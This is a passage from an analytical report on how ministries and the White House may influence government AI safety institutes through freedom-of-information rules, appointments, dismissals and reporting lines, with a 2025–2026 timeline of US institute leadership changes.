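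Exemption 5 will block most drafts and clearance emails from American agencies, because it protects discussions that come before a decision. Agencies must still release facts that they can reasonably separate from the advice, and they can withhold the rest only if they reasonably foresee harm from disclosure. If a requester sues, the agency usually has to give the court a list of the documents it withheld, with the reason for each. The list normally includes dates, senders and recipients, so it could show that the secretary's office received a draft the day before the report stalled, even if the agency withheld the entire draft.

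In Britain, the section 23 exemption is the hardest to overcome. It covers information that came from or relates to the security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, one of the institute's partners. Under the Act, a requester can't override it by arguing the public interest. For policy advice and commercial interests, the department must weigh secrecy against the public interest, and a requester can challenge its judgement before the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator. The department can also refuse a request if finding the material would take more than about 24 hours of work, which is another reason to ask about one report at a time.

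The people under investigation may help decide which records the investigator sees. Section 36 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act lets a government department withhold information only if a "qualified person", in this case a minister, reasonably believes that disclosure would harm the conduct of public affairs. In the US, the press office in the commerce secretary's own office is responsible for reviewing freedom of information requests, according to the Department of Commerce. It also decides whether to issue national news releases, so its emails may be among the records requested.

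In May 2026 Commerce also revoked the order that set up its Freedom of Information Act Council. This was more likely part of a general clear-out than an attempt to limit disclosure, since the department revoked 25 other orders between May and August, including one on vending stands. Investigators can partly get around a single department's control over records by sending the same request to every body that took part in the work. If the US and UK institutes wrote a report together, each may hold the other's comments, and one may release an email that the other has withheld.

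## Appointments, dismissals and reporting lines as evidence

A ministry that chooses who runs an institute may never need to change a draft or delay a report to influence its research. Suppose Halden's ministry appoints a director who sincerely believes that chatbots are mostly harmless. The director approves studies of speed and accuracy but turns down one on medical advice, all without any improper email that an investigator could request.

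Dismissing one director can make the remaining staff cautious. Reporting lines determine who hears about a result while it is still easy to change. If a researcher has a briefing every Friday with the official who markets Halden's chatbot, that official can react to a result before anyone has written the report. The official may also have a say in the researcher's promotion.

Personnel changes are weaker evidence than a changed or missing report. To show that a dismissal influenced research, an investigator has to establish that whoever ordered it wanted different research and that the research changed as a result. Ministers replace directors for many other reasons, including poor management and a wish to work with people they know.

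Suppose an investigator assigns a probability of 0.3 to a new minister wanting to influence findings, and the minister then replaces the director. If 50 percent of ministers who want influence replace the director, and 30 percent of other ministers do too, the likelihood ratio is about 1.7 and the probability rises to 0.42. If replacements by ministers who want influence change the research only half the time, the probability that this one did is about 0.21. By comparison, the late report in the earlier example raised the probability of interference from 0.3 to 0.56.

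### The American sequence

The table lists the main events at the US institute, with the explanations that officials gave for them.

| Date | Event | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, leaves | None |
| February 2025 | Reported plan to dismiss up to 500 NIST staff | None at the time |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns loses the director's post within days | The department chose someone else |
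| July 2026 | Chris Fall, the next director, resigns | The appointment was always temporary |
| From July 2026 | NIST's director also runs the institute | A search for a permanent director |
| October 2026 | Reported plan to move three senior officials to the White House | Coordination problems with Commerce |
| November 2026 | Report that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office | None |

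The Commerce Department already chose the institute's leaders under President Biden, which is the baseline for judging later appointments. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named the senior team, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, according to NIST. Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was still in that post in July 2026, Transformer reported. An administration that wanted to remove everyone associated with the old safety agenda would probably have started with him.

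### Kelly's departure and the threatened cuts

Digital Watch's *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty* reports that Kelly left after about a year, during which the institute reached testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In a farewell post, Kelly praised the staff and looked forward to their future work. Officials appointed under one president often leave when another party wins, so this departure is almost no evidence of pressure on research.

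The threatened cuts look more hostile. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, relayed reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, targeting those on probation, which typically covers an employee's first year. The institute was so new that most of its staff were still on probation, and Meyer warned that the cuts could destroy it.

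But a general rule, not aimed at AI, would have had the same effect. The administration was dismissing probationary staff across the government, and Meyer noted that NIST's semiconductor subsidy office was vulnerable for the same reason. The reports appeared on 19 February, the day after the Senate confirmed Lutnick as commerce secretary, so he is unlikely to have devised the plan.

The institute survived, but the threat of cuts may have affected its work. A researcher who expects to lose their job within weeks has a reason to avoid attention, whatever the motive for the cuts. An investigator could compare the projects staff proposed in early 2025 with those they proposed the previous autumn, then check staff numbers for each team to see whether actual losses explain any change.

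### Why Burns lost the post

Burns had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Duncan wrote in *Sources*, a report for the *Washington Post*, that the Commerce Department had picked Burns and that the White House pushed him out after four days. Transformer reported that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

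The department's account leaves out the White House. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Commerce selected Fall while Burns was still onboarding. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Mitchell originally wrote that Burns would leave the institute, but the outlet changed this, according to a note at the end of the article.

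In both accounts, Commerce chose Burns first, and both could be true if the White House objected and the department then made the formal decision. Commerce also had a reason to present the reversal as its own, since admitting that the White House had overruled it would be embarrassing. The date on which Burns officially became an employee would show whether he had started work, but not who wanted him removed.

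The timing fits a late objection from outside the department better than a late discovery about Burns's career, because the department must have known where he had worked when it chose him. One could reasonably object to the appointment because Burns would have overseen tests of a recent employer's models, but the department could have assigned those tests to someone else.

Even if Burns was removed solely out of hostility to Anthropic, that is weak evidence of what the White House wanted the institute to find. No public account attributes the removal to a test or a report. Staff could still have concluded from it that a favourable result for Anthropic was risky. Outsiders can't check this from the institute's publications, because it has not published an evaluation with an American model as its main subject since it was renamed in June 2025.

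### Fall's resignation and the acting director

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first administration and held posts in the White House science office and naval research. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the Commerce Department confirmed Fall's departure but did not explain the circumstances.

A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. In April, however, a department spokesman had announced Fall as "the next Director" without mentioning a short term, at least in the statement Mitchell quoted. This is only weak evidence against the official's account, because departments seldom announce that a new leader is temporary.

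The official also said that Arvind Raman, NIST's director, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Lutnick swore Raman in on 30 June, according to NIST, so Raman must have begun looking for Fall's successor almost as soon as he arrived. The timing supports the claim that somebody had planned the change, and it would also fit a decision in June to replace Fall.

In July the department expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks". By early December 2026 it was not known to have appointed one, and Raman was still acting director. A failed search is a plausible explanation, because the last two directors lasted a few days and three months respectively. The White House and the department may also disagree about who should get the job.

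Raman's double role matters more for research than the vacancy does. Under the Commerce Department's communications order, the head of NIST or a delegate approves research papers. Unless Raman has delegated that task, he both runs the institute and approves its papers. A separate director could object to Raman if they thought NIST was holding a paper back unfairly, but Raman is unlikely to object to his own decision. An investigator should ask who has approved the institute's publications since July.

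### The informal line to the White House

On 12 October 2026, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House. The officials, whom the report did not name, would report to Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

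Four weeks later the Associated Press, in the story published by ABC News, reported that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the continuing discussions and asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions.

The two stories partly support each other because they cite different kinds of sources. The White House official in the October story had no obvious reason to invent a plan that embarrassed Commerce. But the former officials may have read that story before they spoke to the Associated Press. The stories also differ on the details, since an employee can report informally to the White House without changing jobs. Neither story establishes that the three officials have moved.

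According to the Associated Press, critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the institute's findings could be "altered or muted" to please the technology industry. The story doesn't identify any finding that anyone has changed.

Others argue that being closer to Trump could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs the money. ABC News put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer counted roughly $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. However, Congress controls the budget, so White House allies can only ask for more. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise the institute's funding to $20 million, the most that current House rules allow the bill to provide.

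Both predictions could come true, because a better-funded institute with an important audience could also publish less. The president's next budget request will show whether the closer relationship has helped the institute's funding, but not whether anyone has softened a finding.

### Leadership changes in Britain

The UK institute has had less visible turmoil. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. The appointment fits the minister's instruction to the institute seven months earlier to concentrate on security. It adds only weak evidence of ministerial influence, because the same published policy could explain both the new remit and the new director.

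There is no public account of how the institute chose its directors or what part ministers played. British law generally requires departments to recruit civil servants on merit through fair and open competition, but exceptions can cover temporary posts. An investigator could ask for the job advertisement, the shortlisting criteria and any record of a minister meeting the candidates. If the interim director got the post without a competition, the department should have a record of the exception it used.

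Britain offers a useful comparison for the American worry about an institute's closeness to the White House. Until the end of September 2026, the UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister on AI, a link at least as close as the one reported in Washington. The UK institute kept publishing, including on closed American models and the emotional effects of chatbots, so closeness alone evidently doesn't stop an institute from publishing.

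The comparison is imperfect because Leung's two jobs let a technical expert advise the prime minister directly. The American officials would answer to Cairncross, who reportedly helped order the June halt on publications. His record is a better reason for concern than the office's location.

### Linking a personnel change to research

An investigator can list the projects under way on the day of each appointment, dismissal or change in reporting line and check what happened to them. At the US institute, the list could include the consortium's six task groups and any evaluation that staff had announced or discussed with outside partners. If a new director cancels one project and continues nine similar ones, the investigator should find out what results the cancelled one had produced.

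The institute's published evaluations don't show an obvious break at any of the 2026 changes. It published assessments of Chinese models in May under Fall, in July (the month Fall resigned), and in September under Raman. The May report came too soon after Fall's appointment to reveal much about his choices, since staff had done the tests in April.

The institute has not published a model assessment since the October report about the White House. That gap is less than two months, and the institute previously went about five months without publishing one, between December 2025 and May 2026. The current gap would be more informative if it lasted well into 2027, especially if staff had finished evaluations in the meantime.

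People who leave can provide stronger evidence, but none of the three former directors is known to have accused anyone of interfering with research. Their silence proves little, because they may want to work in government again or may have promised confidentiality. The Associated Press also mentioned other departures without saying how many or why. A researcher who wrote in a resignation letter that an official had blocked a particular study would be a valuable witness, especially if the letter predated press coverage. The investigator should also interview people who left on good terms, because they have less reason to exaggerate.

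Altered drafts would be the best evidence. Suppose staff began briefing Cairncross's office on 1 October. If a September draft said that an American model gave "substantial help" with an attack, and the November version said "limited help" without any new tests, the investigator could look for a message from that office between the two drafts. A similar change in August would need another explanation, because the briefings had not yet begun.

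### Departmental influence or a loss of control

Most of the American events in 2026 suggest the Commerce Department was losing control of the institute. The White House reportedly removed the director the department had picked, and White House officials then reportedly stopped the institute's public reports. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) also addressed its letter of objection to White House officials and only copied Lutnick. The White House's complaint about "coordination problems" in October implies that Commerce had been resisting, or at least failing to keep up.

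The best evidence against this is Lutnick's reported invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute. An account relayed by Reuters dates the invitation to about April, the month Burns lost the job. Lutnick may have wanted their help after a botched appointment, but he may equally have agreed to share the institute once the White House had shown it could overrule his decisions about it.

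Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described Lutnick's influence on AI policy as rising in June, after he imposed export controls on Anthropic's models and led talks on access to advanced AI at the G7 summit. Export controls don't depend on the institute, so he could gain power through one part of his department while losing control of another. His better standing in June did not prevent the October plan.

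Saying that "the White House" gained control is also too vague, because the officials involved may want different things from the institute. Axios reported a deepening clash between Cairncross and Bessent, the treasury secretary, over how to respond to AI risks. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. An investigator should therefore identify the person who receives the institute's results before guessing at a motive.

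I think loss of control is the better explanation, although much of the evidence for it comes from unnamed sources. It makes the department's economic mission a less likely cause of any odd gap in the institute's work after April 2026, but doesn't rule it out, because the institute is still part of NIST, and NIST's director, who now runs the institute, answers to Lutnick.

The shift also makes evidence harder to get. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the national cyber director's office withheld key documents about the government's voluntary AI testing framework despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. An informal arrangement may leave few records anyway. An investigator should therefore ask NIST and the Commerce Department for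 their own copies of messages to Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices, and for calendar entries for any briefings.
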